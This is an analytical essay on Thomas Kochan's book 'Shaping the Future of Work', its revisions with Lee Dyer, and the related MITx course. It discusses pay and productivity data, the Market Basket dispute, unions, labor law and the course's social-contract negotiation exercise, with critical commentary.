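# Thomas Kochan's "Shaping the Future of Work": the book, its revisions with Lee Dyer and the MITx course

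## The 2016 book and its argument that the decline of good jobs was not inevitable

*Shaping the Future of Work*, by Thomas Kochan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is about why good jobs became harder to find in the United States after about 1980 and whether anyone can reverse the decline. Kochan is a scholar of industrial relations, the study of how employers, workers, unions and governments settle the terms of work. Business Expert Press published the book in 2016, and Kochan revised it with Lee Dyer of Cornell University in 2017 and 2021. A free MIT online course of nearly the same name ran alongside the book, and the first edition includes comments from young workers that came from the course.

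Kochan wrote the book late in a long career. His *Resume* (2017) lists a doctorate from the University of Wisconsin in 1973, posts at Cornell, a professorship at MIT from 1980 and, in 1993, a seat on the Commission for the Future of Worker-Management Relations. The book is short, at 184 pages, and Kochan aimed it at people starting work. Hughey (2016), in *'Future of Work' calls for course corrections*, recommended it highly but found it "more ardent call to action than in-depth analysis". That assessment is fair, as the book offers cases and charts more than tests of rival explanations.

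### The social contract at work

Kochan defines the social contract at work as what workers, employers and their communities expect of and owe one another in employment. Kochan (2016) explains in *What Was the Postwar Social Contract* that the term comes from Rousseau and other philosophers, who applied it to citizens and their government. Before the book, he gave almost the same definition in his presidential address to the 52nd annual meeting of the Industrial Relations Research Association, held in Boston on January 7–9, 2000. In the abridged text, *Building a New Social Contract*, Kochan (2000) credits the wording to a working group of scholars and calls the contract a metaphor. He adds that both sides must consent and go on consenting, that each has duties to society as well as to the other, and that the terms must be enforceable in some sense.

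In *New Social Contract*, Shulman and Kochan (2007) described the old bargain as one in which employers rewarded hard work, loyalty and good performance with rising wages, dignity and security. They argued that a different norm had since replaced this bargain, under which employers put the stock price first.

The 2016 book begins with the origins of that bargain. During the Depression of the 1930s, Congress created unemployment insurance, Social Security pensions, a national minimum wage and a legal right to form unions and bargain collectively. During the Second World War, the National War Labor Board, made up of government, business and labor representatives, spread practices that firms kept for decades, including cost-of-living formulas for wages, arbitration of grievances, and employer-provided health insurance and pensions. From the mid-1940s through most of the 1970s, pay rose with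 productivity. Kochan calls this arrangement the postwar social contract and concedes that it served women and minorities less well than men.

The laws were written for a man in full-time production work at a large domestic firm, with a wife at home. They had not changed by 2016, when nearly as many women as men held jobs, people moved between employers and in and out of part-time work, and franchising and contracting often made it unclear who the employer was. Kochan (2016), in *The Next Generation's American Dream*, the book's opening chapter, notes that the United States was the only large industrial economy without a national policy on paid family leave. His basic claim is that policies and business practices from an earlier era have not kept up with globalization, technology and demographic change, and that people can update them if they decide to.

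Kochan acknowledges that the outside forces were strong. In a paper for New America, a think tank, he cites research in which trade with China accounts for 19 percent of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1991 and 2000, and 32 percent between 2000 and 2007. He argues that the decline was still not inevitable, because the move from farming to industry was just as disruptive and institutions lagged then too, yet Americans eventually built new ones that let most workers benefit. He attributes their failure to do so again to inertia. Organizations settle into routines, he writes, and do not respond to gradual change until it is too late, so radical departures are more likely in new organizations than in old ones.

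The argument is weakest on how much credit institutions deserve for the good decades after the war. Pay can also rise because workers are scarce, without anyone feeling obliged to raise it. Kochan's own history is consistent with this. He says it took enormous wartime spending to restore full employment, and that consumers' purchasing power then sustained a strong labor market for years. In the 2000 address he admitted that the tight labor market of the late 1990s was lifting low pay without any new social contract, and said macroeconomic policy makers had in some respects "bailed out our profession". He thought the relief would be temporary. His argument is best read as a claim that institutions decide who shares in growth over the long run. The postwar period alone cannot prove this, because strong demand and strong unions arrived together.

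### Pay and productivity since 1980

Kochan's argument relies mainly on figures from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group with union ties. He reports that over the thirty years from about 1980, the productivity of American workers grew by 80 percent, family income by about 10 percent and average hourly wages by about 6 percent.

The apparent size of such a gap depends partly on how it is measured. Hourly wages leave out employers' payments for health insurance and pensions, which can grow even when wages don't. Family income rises when a family works more hours, as many did when wives took jobs, so not all of the 10 percent came from better pay. Statisticians also usually adjust productivity for the prices of what businesses produce, but wages for the prices of what households buy. If consumer prices rise faster than producers' prices, real wages fall behind productivity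 even where workers keep the same share of revenue.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that consumer prices rose half a percentage point a year faster than output prices for thirty years. A 6 percent rise in wages measured against consumer prices would then be a rise of about 23 percent measured against output prices. If benefits also grew from 15 to 20 percent of total pay over the same period, total pay would be up by about 31 percent, which is much more than 6 percent but still far less than 80 percent.

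Much of the rest depends on whose pay one counts. Average pay that includes executives tracks productivity more closely than the pay of production workers or middle earners does, because most of the income growth of these decades went to the top 1 percent. The broad average is the right measure of whether labor as a whole kept its share. A narrower measure makes more sense for Kochan's question, which is whether ordinary workers shared in the gains. Even so, 80 against 6 probably overstates how much employers held back.

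He also cites evidence that does not rest on the comparison with productivity. Between 2000 and 2011, real earnings fell 4.1 percent for high school graduates, 8.5 percent for college graduates and 3.7 percent for people with master's degrees. They rose only for people with doctorates or professional degrees in medicine, law or business, who together made up 3.7 percent of the employed. These figures fit slightly poorly with the book's first remedy, lifelong education for all. If a college degree did not protect people in that decade, more schooling cannot be the whole answer, and Kochan does not treat it as one.

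### The high road, the low road and Market Basket

Kochan's main evidence that firms had a choice is that some chose differently. Firms with a high-road strategy compete through skill, trust and productivity, aiming for both good profits and good jobs. Firms with a low-road strategy treat labor mainly as a cost to minimize and control. Kochan names Southwest in airlines, Costco in retail, SAS in software and Kaiser Permanente in health care as high-road companies. Their competitors faced the same markets and could buy the same machines, so neither can have made the low road unavoidable. This inference holds for the firms he names but is weaker for whole industries, because Kochan picked companies that had succeeded, and a firm that tried the high road and failed would not be on his list.

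His favorite case is Market Basket, a family-owned New England grocery chain that in 2014 had 71 stores and 25,000 employees. Its chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, combined low prices with a well-paid and loyal workforce. That June a rival branch of the family gained control, dismissed him and looked for ways to pay more cash to the owners. Executives, store managers, clerks, drivers and warehouse workers protested for six weeks to get him back. In *What the Market Basket deal says about American workers*, Kochan (2014) reports that rallies drew up to 10,000 people and that 68 of the 71 store managers said they would work for nobody else. Customers shopped elsewhere and taped their receipts to Market Basket's windows. By one estimate in OnLabor's *A Backgrounder*, sales fell 95 percent; the company cut the hours of thousands of part-time workers, most of whom kept picketing. The board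 gave in, and Demoulas bought his relatives' 50.5 percent of the company for $1.6 billion.

Kochan drew a legal lesson from the affair as well as a business one. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 (the Wagner Act) did not protect the managers and supervisors who joined in, so the owners could lawfully have fired them for it. In 2015 he also helped write an MIT case study of the company, which described its profit sharing with employees, flexible moves between part-time and full-time work, and close ties with local suppliers.

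The family quarrel resumed, and in May 2025 the board, by then controlled by Demoulas's three sisters, suspended him over allegations that he was planning a work stoppage. In July it dismissed two executives close to him. Kochan told GBH News, in *Latest family feud at Market Basket has customers asking what to do* (2025), that trying to run the chain for the greatest short-term return would be "a disaster for Market Basket", and he urged both sides to bring in a mediator. Mediation failed, and the board fired Demoulas in September. A Delaware judge upheld the dismissal on April 20, 2026, as NHPR (2026) reported. The judge did not dispute that Demoulas had run a successful business, but found that the directors had reason to see his resistance to oversight and refusal to compromise with his sisters as a threat to the company. The sisters own 60 percent of the shares, according to Bloomberg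 Law's *Ex-Grocery Chain CEO Loses Fight With Sisters Over Ouster* (2026).

Boston 25 News reported that Demoulas decided not to appeal. At the end of April the company announced that Chuck Casassa, who started as a teenage bagger in 1976, would become president. It had not yet named a chief executive, according to the Concord Monitor's *Operations director will take over as Market Basket president* (2026). The board says the company is not for sale and will keep low prices and profit sharing.

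One passage of the ruling bears on how Kochan uses the case. According to CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas*, the judge accepted that the directors sincerely believed Demoulas had been behind the 2014 walkout and would try it again. This doesn't establish who organized the protest, but it allows a less flattering account of 2014, in which employees backed one side of an ownership fight. They won because the man they wanted was able to buy the company. They had no formal say in who ran it then or in 2025. Market Basket remains decent evidence that a grocer can pay well and prosper, but it was always a fragile model of worker power because it depended on one owner.

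### Technology as something to steer

Kochan discusses technology in only a few pages of the opening chapter. He accepts the prediction that digital technology will eliminate large numbers of good jobs. He compares it with the first industrial machinery in Britain, which some of the home weavers whose trade it threatened, the Luddites, tried to destroy. He says such changes always displace some workers and disrupt their families, but eventually bring growth and new jobs for people with the right skills. As an example from his own life, he says he would rather type in a warm house than go out on winter mornings to milk cows.

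Kochan rejects the idea that the direction of technology is fixed. In his account, engineers have for too long learned to focus on cutting labor costs. He wants universities, governments and companies to reward inventions that draw on people's skills, and he wants firms to train workers and reorganize work as they install new systems. This argument also goes back to the 2000 address, where he told his colleagues to see markets and technology as shaped by people and institutions rather than as outside forces.

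The book's example is Kaiser Permanente, a large health care organization. Electronic medical records eliminated the work of the clerks who maintained paper charts. Kaiser retrained those clerks for new jobs, in which they used the electronic records to promote preventive care and remind patients about checkups. The case shows that an employer can install a labor-saving system and keep its people, but not how often that is possible. Kochan doesn't say how many clerks were retrained or what it cost, and Kaiser was an unusual employer, with a partnership between management and unions about which he had co-written a book. An eventual adjustment also doesn't help a worker who loses a job at fifty, and by Kochan's own account the adjustment to the industrial economy took a long time. Researchers, including Kochan, later studied whether involving workers early in the choice of technology improves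 the result.

### Why workers need bargaining power

Kochan gives two reasons why companies may not take the high road without pressure, even if it pays. A generation of managers learned in business school to put shareholders first, and executives' pay came to depend on short-term share value. Persuasion alone will not undo that. "Power also matters," he writes, and after the war that power came from unions, which could win their members terms that an employer would not have offered unprompted. By the time of his 2000 address, collective bargaining had shrunk to cover fewer than one in seven American workers.

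Kochan wants more than a revival of the old unions, which he says most young people see as a relic, if they think of them at all. He proposes looser networks and organizations that help people find good jobs, keep their skills current and put pressure on bad employers, and he mentions apps on which workers rate companies. The 2000 address is more specific about how this might work. A union would recruit individuals without first having to win a majority in their workplace, and would keep them for life, much as a university keeps its alumni. It would offer portable benefits, training and job contacts, because for many workers being able to leave easily is as good a source of bargaining power as having a voice inside the firm. This is most true of people whose skills are in demand. A clerk with few other job offers gains little leverage from an app, and for such workers Kochan still relies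 on collective action and the law.

### Private collaboration or government action

In *Book Review*, the labor historian Sanford Jacoby calls the book excellent and engaging but thinks it gets the balance between private effort and law wrong. He observes that Kochan mentions stronger government support for reform but gives "relatively greater emphasis to collaboration among private actors", which Jacoby attributes to Kochan's own experiences and predilections.

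A good deal in the book counts against this. Kochan calls for paid family leave, a higher minimum wage, new laws on hours and labor relations, and a rule that government contractors pay fair wages. In *Shaping the future of work*, an MIT Sloan interview about the book, he explains that enforcing wage rules and raising the minimum wage would narrow the cost difference between low-road and high-road business strategies, so decent employers would have less to fear from low-wage competitors. The book's second chapter is largely a history of government action, from which he concludes that labor legislation needs a strong political champion, a well-staffed Department of Labor, and scholars who know what has worked.

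But the order in which Kochan expects things to happen supports Jacoby. "All innovations are local," he writes, meaning that states and private firms try something out first and the federal government then spreads it. That makes government a "catalyst" and leaves the initiative with others. The New Deal fits this pattern, since Wisconsin and New York had tried out much of it beforehand, but it is a poor example of collaboration. Roosevelt's Congress passed its laws over the protests of much of organized business. Kochan himself quotes the head of General Motors and a leading business association denouncing Social Security, and says that business strongly opposed the minimum wage. Yet for a new round of laws, he looks to a groundswell of young workers with allies in business, labor and education.

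## The online course from 2015 to 2021: how it taught, who took it and how it was used

Kochan reached those young workers most directly through a free massive open online course (MOOC), which anyone in the world could join. He first ran it in 2015, the year before the book came out, and offered a revised version every year until 2020. MITx, MIT's MOOC program, produced the course, and learners took it on edX, a platform MIT had founded with Harvard.

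### From an MBA class to a course for anyone

According to MIT Open Learning's *Shaping the future of work* (2021), Kochan had no interest in online teaching when MIT began developing MOOCs in 2011, but changed his mind when he saw a way to reach people who were living through the changes he studied. He started from one of his MBA courses, Managing Sustainable Businesses for People and Profits. In *Adapting Content, Communicating Differently*, Kochan (2016) writes that he had to break his material into five-minute videos that each made a single point.

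He also brought in the MBA students as teaching assistants. They started online discussions with stories from their own experience and answered some of the questions. After a few weeks, one of them told him that "people out there in the workforce don't think the way we do". Kochan (2016), in *Teaching Online to Improve Residential Education*, writes that this alone would have made the course a success, because she would one day lead such people.

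The 2016 version is the best documented, because MIT OpenCourseWare, the university's free archive of teaching materials, kept its videos and assignments. Schmitt's *Best Free MOOCs In Business For March* (2016) gave a start date of March 28 and a workload of three to five hours a week for seven weeks. In MIT OpenCourseWare's *Syllabus* (2016), Kochan named young people as his first audience. He also wanted to reach anyone worried about inequality and the shortage of good jobs, and to recruit leaders in business, labor, government and education as partners.

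MIT OpenCourseWare's *Resource Index* (2016) lists the weekly topics, which followed much the same order as the book's argument. Learners began with the state of the job market and the postwar social contract, then looked at what changed in the 1980s and what corporations are for. The fourth week covered new technology, with a case study of Uber, and the fifth covered unions and newer kinds of worker advocacy. The last two weeks were for a negotiation and a live closing session.

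A typical week opened with a poll on the topic. Learners then watched the videos, did the reading, argued on a forum and took a second poll on whether they had changed their minds. For those who wanted a certificate, 40 percent of the grade came from simple questions about the videos and 60 percent from five assignments, which other learners marked using criteria from the course team. Each learner marked the work of five classmates a week. Peer marking made written assignments possible for a very large class, but it meant that beginners judged each other's work.

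One assignment was a career plan. Learners filled in a free questionnaire from the US Department of Labor that matched their aptitudes to occupations, talked to people who did those jobs, and wrote down how the plan would affect their families. In the closing session, Kochan said he thought most of the learning came from the conversations.

For another assignment, learners interviewed an employee about working conditions, using questions drawn from research on high-road firms, and then said whether they would take a job at that person's workplace. Sixty percent said yes. Kochan put the chance of a yes at 75 percent when the workplace had the high-road features, and he called this good news for employers who want to attract talent. The result is only suggestive, because each learner both recorded the practices and judged the job, after weeks of lectures in favor of those practices.

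### The social contract negotiation

In the sixth week, learners tried to write a new social contract at work. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Assignments and Polls* (2016), the exercise put them in groups of four and assigned each person a role: management, labor, the federal government or education. It was supposed to take one to two hours.

Before negotiating, each learner filled in a survey from the point of view of their assigned role. It listed 25 issues in five categories: workforce skills, representation, organizational performance, pay and rewards, and work and family. Learners ranked the five issues within each category, with no ties, and then ranked the categories. They were also instructed to work out what the other three parties had at stake. The groups then negotiated in writing on the course website, where possible with people in the same time zone. An MBA student helped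 each group with scheduling and questions but did not take sides on the terms.

In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's video guide, the labor representative asks for more government grants for training. Government agrees to pay, but only for skills in short supply. Management wants the money to go to employers, who know which skills they need, and education wants some of it for developing courses. Government then says the scheme needs funding and suggests one cent for every hour worked, or about $20 a year for a full-time worker. The other three accept a government program if they have a say in running it. The organizers wanted agreements this detailed, in two or three paragraphs that set out who would do what, who would pay and what should result.

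The organizers also barred government-funded training from each group's first two agreements. Earlier groups had picked it so often that they wanted people to try something harder. Training is the easiest thing for the four parties to agree on, because all of them can gain from it and it doesn't settle how much anyone gets paid or who makes decisions at work.

Afterwards each member entered the terms separately in a settlement survey and rated how important the agreement was to their role and how satisfied they were with the process. Group members could paste in identical text, but if their entries differed, the organizers took this as a sign that the agreement might not be stable.

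People from 44 countries took part in 2016 and produced about 157 agreements between two, three or all four parties. Kochan didn't say whether that number counts agreements or survey entries, and one four-party deal could generate four entries. Lifelong learning was prominent despite the restriction on training. Many groups tied training to performance or pay. Profit sharing, flexibility and worker representation were also common. Some European groups wanted to extend training and representation to people who find work through online platforms.

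The organizers eventually ran the simulation three times online and eight times face to face. The same themes recurred: fair treatment and representation, better organizational performance, investment in skills, rewards and benefits for workers, and work-life balance. This consistency is less informative than it looks, because the themes nearly match the survey form's five categories. Learners' choices within those categories, and the trade-offs they were willing to make, are better evidence of their thinking.

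### Who enrolled, and what their answers can show

By the closing session on May 10, 2016, 4,299 people from 144 countries had enrolled, with a median age of 31. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Instructor Insights* (2016), 41 percent had college degrees and another 30 percent had advanced degrees, while 19 percent had gone no further than high school. They included electricians, musicians, physical therapists and professors. Some were teachers looking for classroom material, and some were union leaders who wanted to know what others thought of unions.

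Of the 4,299 people who signed up, only 130 had verified enrollment, the paid option that led to a certificate. Of those 130, 63 percent earned one, or about 82 people, which is 2 percent of everyone who enrolled. Joining was free and many people wanted only some of the material, so the small share doesn't mean the course failed. The total may also include people who never watched a video.

These learners had chosen a course about fixing work, and 71 percent had a degree, compared with about a third of American adults at the time, so they did not represent the general public in any country. Kochan noted that 18 or 19 percent were current or former union members, which he said was higher than the US figure. The comparison is loose because official membership rates count only current members.

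The poll results therefore describe only the class. Over 80 percent thought that wages and productivity should rise together. When asked for their top priority at work, 26 percent chose a good balance between work and family, and nearly as many chose having an impact on problems in society. Comparing the same people's answers before and after each topic could in principle show whether the teaching changed anyone's mind, although the people who stayed may have been the ones who liked the argument.

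The negotiation exercise is even weaker evidence of public opinion. Someone who plays management proposes what they imagine a manager would accept, and the organizers noticed that participants brought their own experience of work to their roles. At the end of the 2016 course, Kochan asked why the wider society could not find common ground if learners could do so in the exercise. One answer is that the learners had nothing at stake. They had promised to stay until they reached an agreement, and those taking the course for a grade got extra credit for the exercise. A real employer can refuse to bargain, and a real union leader has to persuade the members to accept the deal.

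The exercise also leans toward the view of change that Jacoby criticized in the book. Government was one of four parties, and the settlement survey recorded only what the parties agreed to, so the government player could not do what Congress did under Roosevelt and impose a minimum wage that management rejected.

The agreements are still useful as proposals. They show which combinations of terms people found acceptable after trying to see them from four sides, and a union or an employer could test one in a real negotiation. They cannot show how many voters or workers would support it. The same is true of the suggestions from later learners that Kochan (2021) used in *Building a new social contract in the United States* to recommend steps to the incoming administration.

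### The 2019 rewrite and the end of the course

The course changed gradually at first. By 2017 it ran for eight weeks. MIT Sloan's *Free MITx online course on Shaping the Future of Work to start* (2017) lists among its topics how people might influence the design and use of technology to improve their jobs. In 2018 Kochan spent more time on divisions in society and on building a new social contract.

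The large revision came in 2019. Meghan Perdue, a scientist at the MITx Digital Learning Lab, had taken the course and approached Kochan with ideas after he gave a talk there. He asked her to review the whole syllabus and say what she would change. By her account they rewrote 90 percent of it, and she became a co-instructor.

The new version was called Shaping Work of the Future. *MIT To Launch Free 'Work Of The Future' Course* (Allen, 2019) reported that Kochan would lead it with Elisabeth Reynolds, the director of MIT's Task Force on the Work of the Future, which MIT had set up the previous spring to study how new technology was affecting jobs. In a letter published in Boston Global Forum's *The exciting course "Shaping Work of the Future"* (2019), Kochan promised special emphasis on how AI and robotics could create better work and broadly shared prosperity. He had already told the 2016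 class that technology should strengthen human judgment, but the subject now had a much larger place in the course and a research program to support it.

Learners could start the 2020 version at any time from January 7, 2020, to January 6, 2021, according to PR Newswire (2020), whereas they had to join earlier versions during a single eight-week period. The eight classes included one on emerging technologies, one on skills and education, and one each on business, labor and government. The economist David Autor contributed a lecture on the past and future of work, and learners were asked for a "personal impact plan" in the final class. Those who finished could post proposals for a new social contract, debate them and help select the best for a final vote. Kochan and Dyer drafted the contract in their 2021 edition with learners from this version.

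In a vote, unlike a negotiation, a proposal can win because it is popular with the people who take such courses, without anyone having to persuade a reluctant employer or work out who pays. But people vote for what they themselves want, so a vote shows learners' own views more directly than a role-play can.

Kochan had first aimed the course at people entering the job market, but teachers and people in mid-career also enrolled, and technology became a regular subject of argument. Perdue said many learners arrived with "a sense of despair and anxiety" and that the course gave them a way to think about their fears. Some learners kept answering one another on the forums well after the course had ended. One learner from 2020 resolved to spend more time coaching junior staff. Kochan hoped for this sort of effect, but a single testimonial is weak evidence that it was common.

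In 2021 MIT Open Learning reported that Kochan was archiving the course after six years and tens of thousands of enrollments, and that he planned another for worker representatives. *MITx course "Shaping Work of the Future" begins today* (2023), a notice from J-WEL, an education program at MIT, must come from March 2019, when the rewritten course began, because it describes an event in April 2019 as less than two weeks away. The date it carries, August 15, 2023, is almost certainly when someone republished it.

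### Classes, local chapters and the archive

Many people studied the material together in person. According to MIT Better World's *Behind the MOOC*, classes at Cornell and Rutgers met weekly in 2016 with their own professors to work through it and then joined the online forums. Dyer led the Cornell class. His students, who were preparing for careers in human resources, wrote part of the closing session. They advised their future profession to recruit for both technical skill and teamwork, and to expect low-wage competition abroad to put pressure on pay.

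In 2018 Kochan wrote to the Labor and Employment Relations Association, the successor to the association he had addressed in 2000, about other uses for the course. In the letter, *on-line MITx course on Shaping the Future of Work*, he wrote that Dyer would teach the material at Cornell again and that several community groups planned to build discussions around it. He also suggested that members run a short version of the negotiation at a local chapter meeting. The Rhode Island chapter had tried this in 2017, and Kochan thought it had gone "quite well". The association's members already study or practice labor relations, so they were a favorable audience for the exercise.

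Kochan also used the videos in his own MBA teaching. For a special week of leadership classes at MIT Sloan, he planned three online modules and a fourth in which students met to discuss what they had learned and where to direct their efforts. More students signed up than there was room for. He believed that the course video business schools replayed most was an interview with John Reed, a former head of Citicorp, who argued that a company must make a profit but also look after its customers and employees.

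For Kochan, the real measure of success was whether colleagues elsewhere would treat the course as a prototype. Kochan (2016) hoped they would add their own material to a shared collection on work and employment. OpenCourseWare partly serves this purpose, since anyone can still teach with its videos, assignments and negotiation guide. But its copy of the course dates from 2016, so it includes the history, the high-road cases and the bargaining exercise, and none of the material on AI and robotics that Kochan, Perdue and Reynolds added in 2019.

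## The 2017 and 2021 editions with Lee Dyer: what each party would owe under a new social contract

Kochan and Dyer replaced the first edition about eighteen months after it came out. In MIT Sloan's *Why we need a new social contract now* (2017), Kochan explains that he had expected to update the book, but not so soon. The 2016 US election, Britain's vote to leave the European Union and events elsewhere in Europe had exposed deep divisions, and he thought few people had realized how wide the gap between winners and losers had become. He expected new technology to create more winners and losers.

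MIT Press published the revision on August 25, 2017, in MITxPress, a series that turned online course material into books. The 232-page revision had a new subtitle, *A Handbook for Action and a New Social Contract*. Routledge published the next edition on November 25, 2020, but officially dated it 2021, so citations disagree about the year.

### What changed between the editions

The 2016 book opened with a chapter on whether the next generation could achieve the American dream. By the Routledge edition, the first chapter was about building a new social contract at work, and it covered displaced factory workers, Google employees and people worried about robots as well as young job seekers. To connect lost jobs with political division, Kochan and Dyer cite work by David Autor and colleagues on the places that lost the most jobs to imports. People there came to rely more on unemployment and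 disability payments, married less, had fewer children and shifted from moderate toward more extreme candidates. This is good evidence that losing jobs can change how people vote, but it is weaker support for the proposed solution because it doesn't show what happens when good jobs return.

The Routledge edition also has a better comparison of pay with productivity. The new figures, again from the Economic Policy Institute, count benefits as well as wages, which addresses one objection to the 2016 numbers, though not the one about price indexes. They show productivity growth of 77 percent since the early 1970s and growth in wages and benefits of about 12 percent.

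A chart shows that labor's share of national income held steady for most of the later twentieth century, then fell from 64 percent in 2000 to about 58 percent in 2016. If labor as a whole kept its share until 2000, most of the gains ordinary workers missed in the 1980s and 1990s went to better-paid employees, not to owners. A new contract would therefore have to deal with pay differences among employees as well as the split between wages and profits.

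Kochan and Dyer's main new example is the Google walkout of November 1, 2018. About 20,000 employees protested after a report that the company had given multimillion-dollar severance packages to executives accused of sexual misconduct. Their demands included an end to forced arbitration of harassment and discrimination claims, a commitment to equal pay and opportunity, and an employee representative on the board. Google made arbitration voluntary in those cases. Kochan and Dyer write that US labor law did not protect the protesters, because some were managers, some demands fell outside the topics an employer must negotiate, and many participants worked for contractors. This is too sweeping. The law protects ordinary employees who stop work together over their own conditions, with or without a union, though it gave the protesters no way to make Google discuss a board seat.

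Kochan and Dyer treat the walkout as a sign of a "voice gap", meaning that workers have less influence than they think they should. In their national survey, most workers reported such a gap on many matters, including pay, respect and training.

The Routledge edition ends with a postscript on COVID-19. In an October 2020 interview with Roche (2021), published in *Distinguished Scholar Series*, Kochan compared the pandemic with the Depression and hoped it would push government to act. In 2016 he had expected states and firms to experiment first and the federal government to follow. By 2020 he wanted a new administration to start on its first day and get its program through in two years, before midterm elections cost it seats in Congress.

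### What business and labor would owe

Business leaders would owe their workers a high-road strategy. The 2017 edition advises them to re-examine what they think a firm is for, study companies that already compete this way, and resist pressure from Wall Street for short-term profit. In *How to make 'work of the future' work for everyone*, Stackpole describes the more detailed version that Kochan taught executives. A company should link pay to profits, offer flexible hours and paid leave for parents and caregivers, train people before a new system becomes central to their jobs, and compensate anyone whose job suffers. Kochan stresses that no single practice is enough, because each works better alongside the others. For instance, profit sharing means little to people who have no say in how the work gets done.

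Kochan and Dyer give human resources managers a separate duty. They complain that these managers have too often acted as perfect agents of chief executives. Kochan told Roche that the profession should also act as an agent of the workforce, with an independent voice and standards that its members enforce on one another. It is hard to see what would hold these managers to this, since they work for the chief executive and, unlike doctors and lawyers, have no license that could be revoked.

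Unions would owe workers representation in the forms workers want, and owe employers a willingness to solve problems jointly. Kochan calls himself a friendly critic of the labor movement. He and Dyer warn that unions could end up as a "footnote in the history of the 20th century" if they fail to innovate. Kochan thinks workers now want a direct voice rather than another institution telling them what it will do for them.

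Kochan's examples of newer organizations include Coworker.org, which helps employees petition companies such as Starbucks for better scheduling, and OUR Walmart, which uses AI tools to tell Walmart workers about their rights. OUR Walmart also bought shares in the company so that it could argue for a worker on the board, though Kochan says its members know they won't get one. In 2017 he said he didn't know whether such efforts would ever give workers a voice on a large scale.

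Kochan's examples of partnership with employers include Kaiser Permanente, where more than 3,500 teams of doctors, technicians and service employees work on improving care, and the utility American Water. He also studied Saturn, a General Motors car company with joint management at every level, which General Motors shut down in 2010. The partnership could improve how Saturn made cars, but it did not give workers enough power to keep the company open.

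### What government and education would owe

Government would owe a livable minimum wage, paid family and sick leave, wider access to higher education, and new labor law. Kochan (2020), in *Worker Voice, Representation, and Implications for Public Policies*, argues that the law inherited from the 1930s provides a more limited form of representation than workers now want and need. In 2017 he had expected updating the country's labor laws, one at a time, to take a decade.

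Kochan takes a less conventional position on gig workers, who find jobs through apps such as Uber's. He opposes bringing all of them under the existing national labor relations law because he thinks it would hamper both their efforts to organize and the companies' innovation. He would instead guarantee them safety, protection from discrimination, compensation for injury, a voice, and a way to resolve disputes, including disputes about the algorithms that control their work. This would help people who want a few flexible hours, but it could also give companies a reason to move ordinary employees into a cheaper category. The size of that risk would depend largely on whom the law classified as a gig worker.

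In the chapter "Married for Life: Workers and Educators", educators would owe people opportunities to learn throughout their careers. Schools and colleges would teach technical literacy and build apprenticeships into their courses, and community colleges would work with employers on training. Kochan also wants to hold workers accountable for taking these opportunities.

### How the duties depend on one another

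Training shows most clearly how the parties depend on one another. An employer that pays for general skills may lose the worker to a competitor that pays for none, so each firm has a reason to spend too little. Public incentives and industry-wide programs can spread the cost, but colleges then need employers to tell them which skills to teach. Autor told Stackpole that unions used to provide much of the country's apprenticeship training, which withered as union coverage fell. An education policy that leaves out unions therefore has to replace that training.

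Business also relies on government for a wage floor that protects high-road firms from rivals that pay less, and on labor to help build trust with workers. Workers are more likely to trust profit sharing if someone independent of management can check the figures.

The hardest dependence to resolve is between unions and government, because each needs the other to act first. Kochan told Roche that unions need changes in the law to remove obstacles to organizing. But he told MIT Sloan that the laws probably won't change until the workforce tells legislators what it wants, and unions are among the few organizations that can deliver that message at scale. A crisis like the Depression can break the deadlock. State laws and informal groups can too, which may explain why Kochan puts so much hope in organizations that don't need to win a union election.

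### The contract that learners helped draft

Kochan and Dyer drafted the contract with people taking the MITx course in 2020. According to MIT Open Learning's summary, government must raise minimum wages to a livable standard and open higher education to all, and education must add technical literacy and apprenticeships. Labor must work with employers to represent the workforce and bring in technology that enhances human work, and corporate leaders should invest in lifelong learning. The course stayed open for some weeks after the book came out, so the last people to enroll cannot have influenced the printed text.

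MIT Open Learning describes this contract as a new chapter titled "The New Social Contract", but Routledge's contents list has no chapter of that name. It lists an introduction, two chapters on the old contract and its demise, one chapter for each of the four parties, "A Call to Action" and the COVID-19 postscript. The learners' text is most likely in "A Call to Action", the only chapter about next steps that isn't devoted to a single party, but the titles alone are not enough to confirm that.

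In *Building a new social contract in the United States*, published in March 2021, Kochan reported what learners considered most important. They wanted business leaders to work with employees to improve performance and to give workers a significant voice in corporate governance. They wanted unions to represent workers effectively, but as partners, not adversaries. They said government should balance power in society and reform labor law to give workers more ways to be heard.

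The demand for a voice in governance goes further than the duty to pay for training, because it would let workers help decide how a company uses its money. It is also hard to reconcile with the wish for non-adversarial unions, because few boards have offered employees a vote unprompted, and a union that wanted one would probably have to fight for it.

In the paper, Kochan recommended steps the new Biden administration could take to establish the contract and heal the country's divisions. The program he had described to Roche five months earlier began with jobs, because the pandemic had put millions of people out of work, many of them women, minorities and low-wage workers. Government would employ people on renewable energy and infrastructure, with good labor standards. It would also pay for retraining, rebuild worker voice, and extend sick leave, family leave and unemployment insurance to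 people the existing rules left out. He also wanted labor-management partnership to be a core principle of the next labor policy.

Kochan had at least one close contact in the Biden administration. Elisabeth Reynolds, who taught the last version of the course with him, joined the National Economic Council in March 2021.

### Townsend's criticisms of the 2017 edition

Phela Townsend (2017), reviewing the handbook in the *ILR Review*, a Cornell journal of labor research, praised it as informative without being too didactic, and as a rare attempt at a blueprint for a new contract in the digital era. But Townsend doubted that the advice to business leaders went deep enough. Profit maximization is built into law, public policy and higher education, as well as executives' beliefs about what a firm is for. New companies also enter concentrated industries where dominant firms hold the data and help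 shape the rules. Over time, Townsend argued, new firms start to behave like the established ones.

This is a serious problem for the chapter on business, because a chief executive who reads it and resists pressure from Wall Street can still lose the job to someone who won't. The problem is less serious for the book as a whole, since Kochan and Dyer also want minimum wages, stronger worker representation and new labor law, all of which would constrain executives whatever they believe.

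Townsend also criticized the book for giving each party a separate chapter, because this might encourage them to act separately. The most important changes may have to be made jointly, and the book offered less on how the parties would work together.

The 2021 edition partly answers this. Its contract lists the duties of all four parties together, and people from outside the universities helped to write it. Kochan had also pressed the point in a Labor Day op-ed in The Hill, written while Democrats were competing for the presidential nomination. He asked leaders from the four groups to negotiate a workplace compact, and told the candidates to "hold all these stakeholders' feet to the fire". But the Routledge edition still gives each party its own chapter, and a list of duties doesn't establish who acts first or what happens to a party that fails to do its share.

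The new edition offers less on entrenched profit maximization. The chapter for business leaders kept its title, and the duty the edition gives them, according to MIT Open Learning, is to fund training. Fully meeting Townsend's objection would require a law that changes who controls a company. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already proposed such a law in 2018, under which employees of very large corporations would elect at least 40 percent of the directors. The Google protesters and Kochan's learners wanted something similar.

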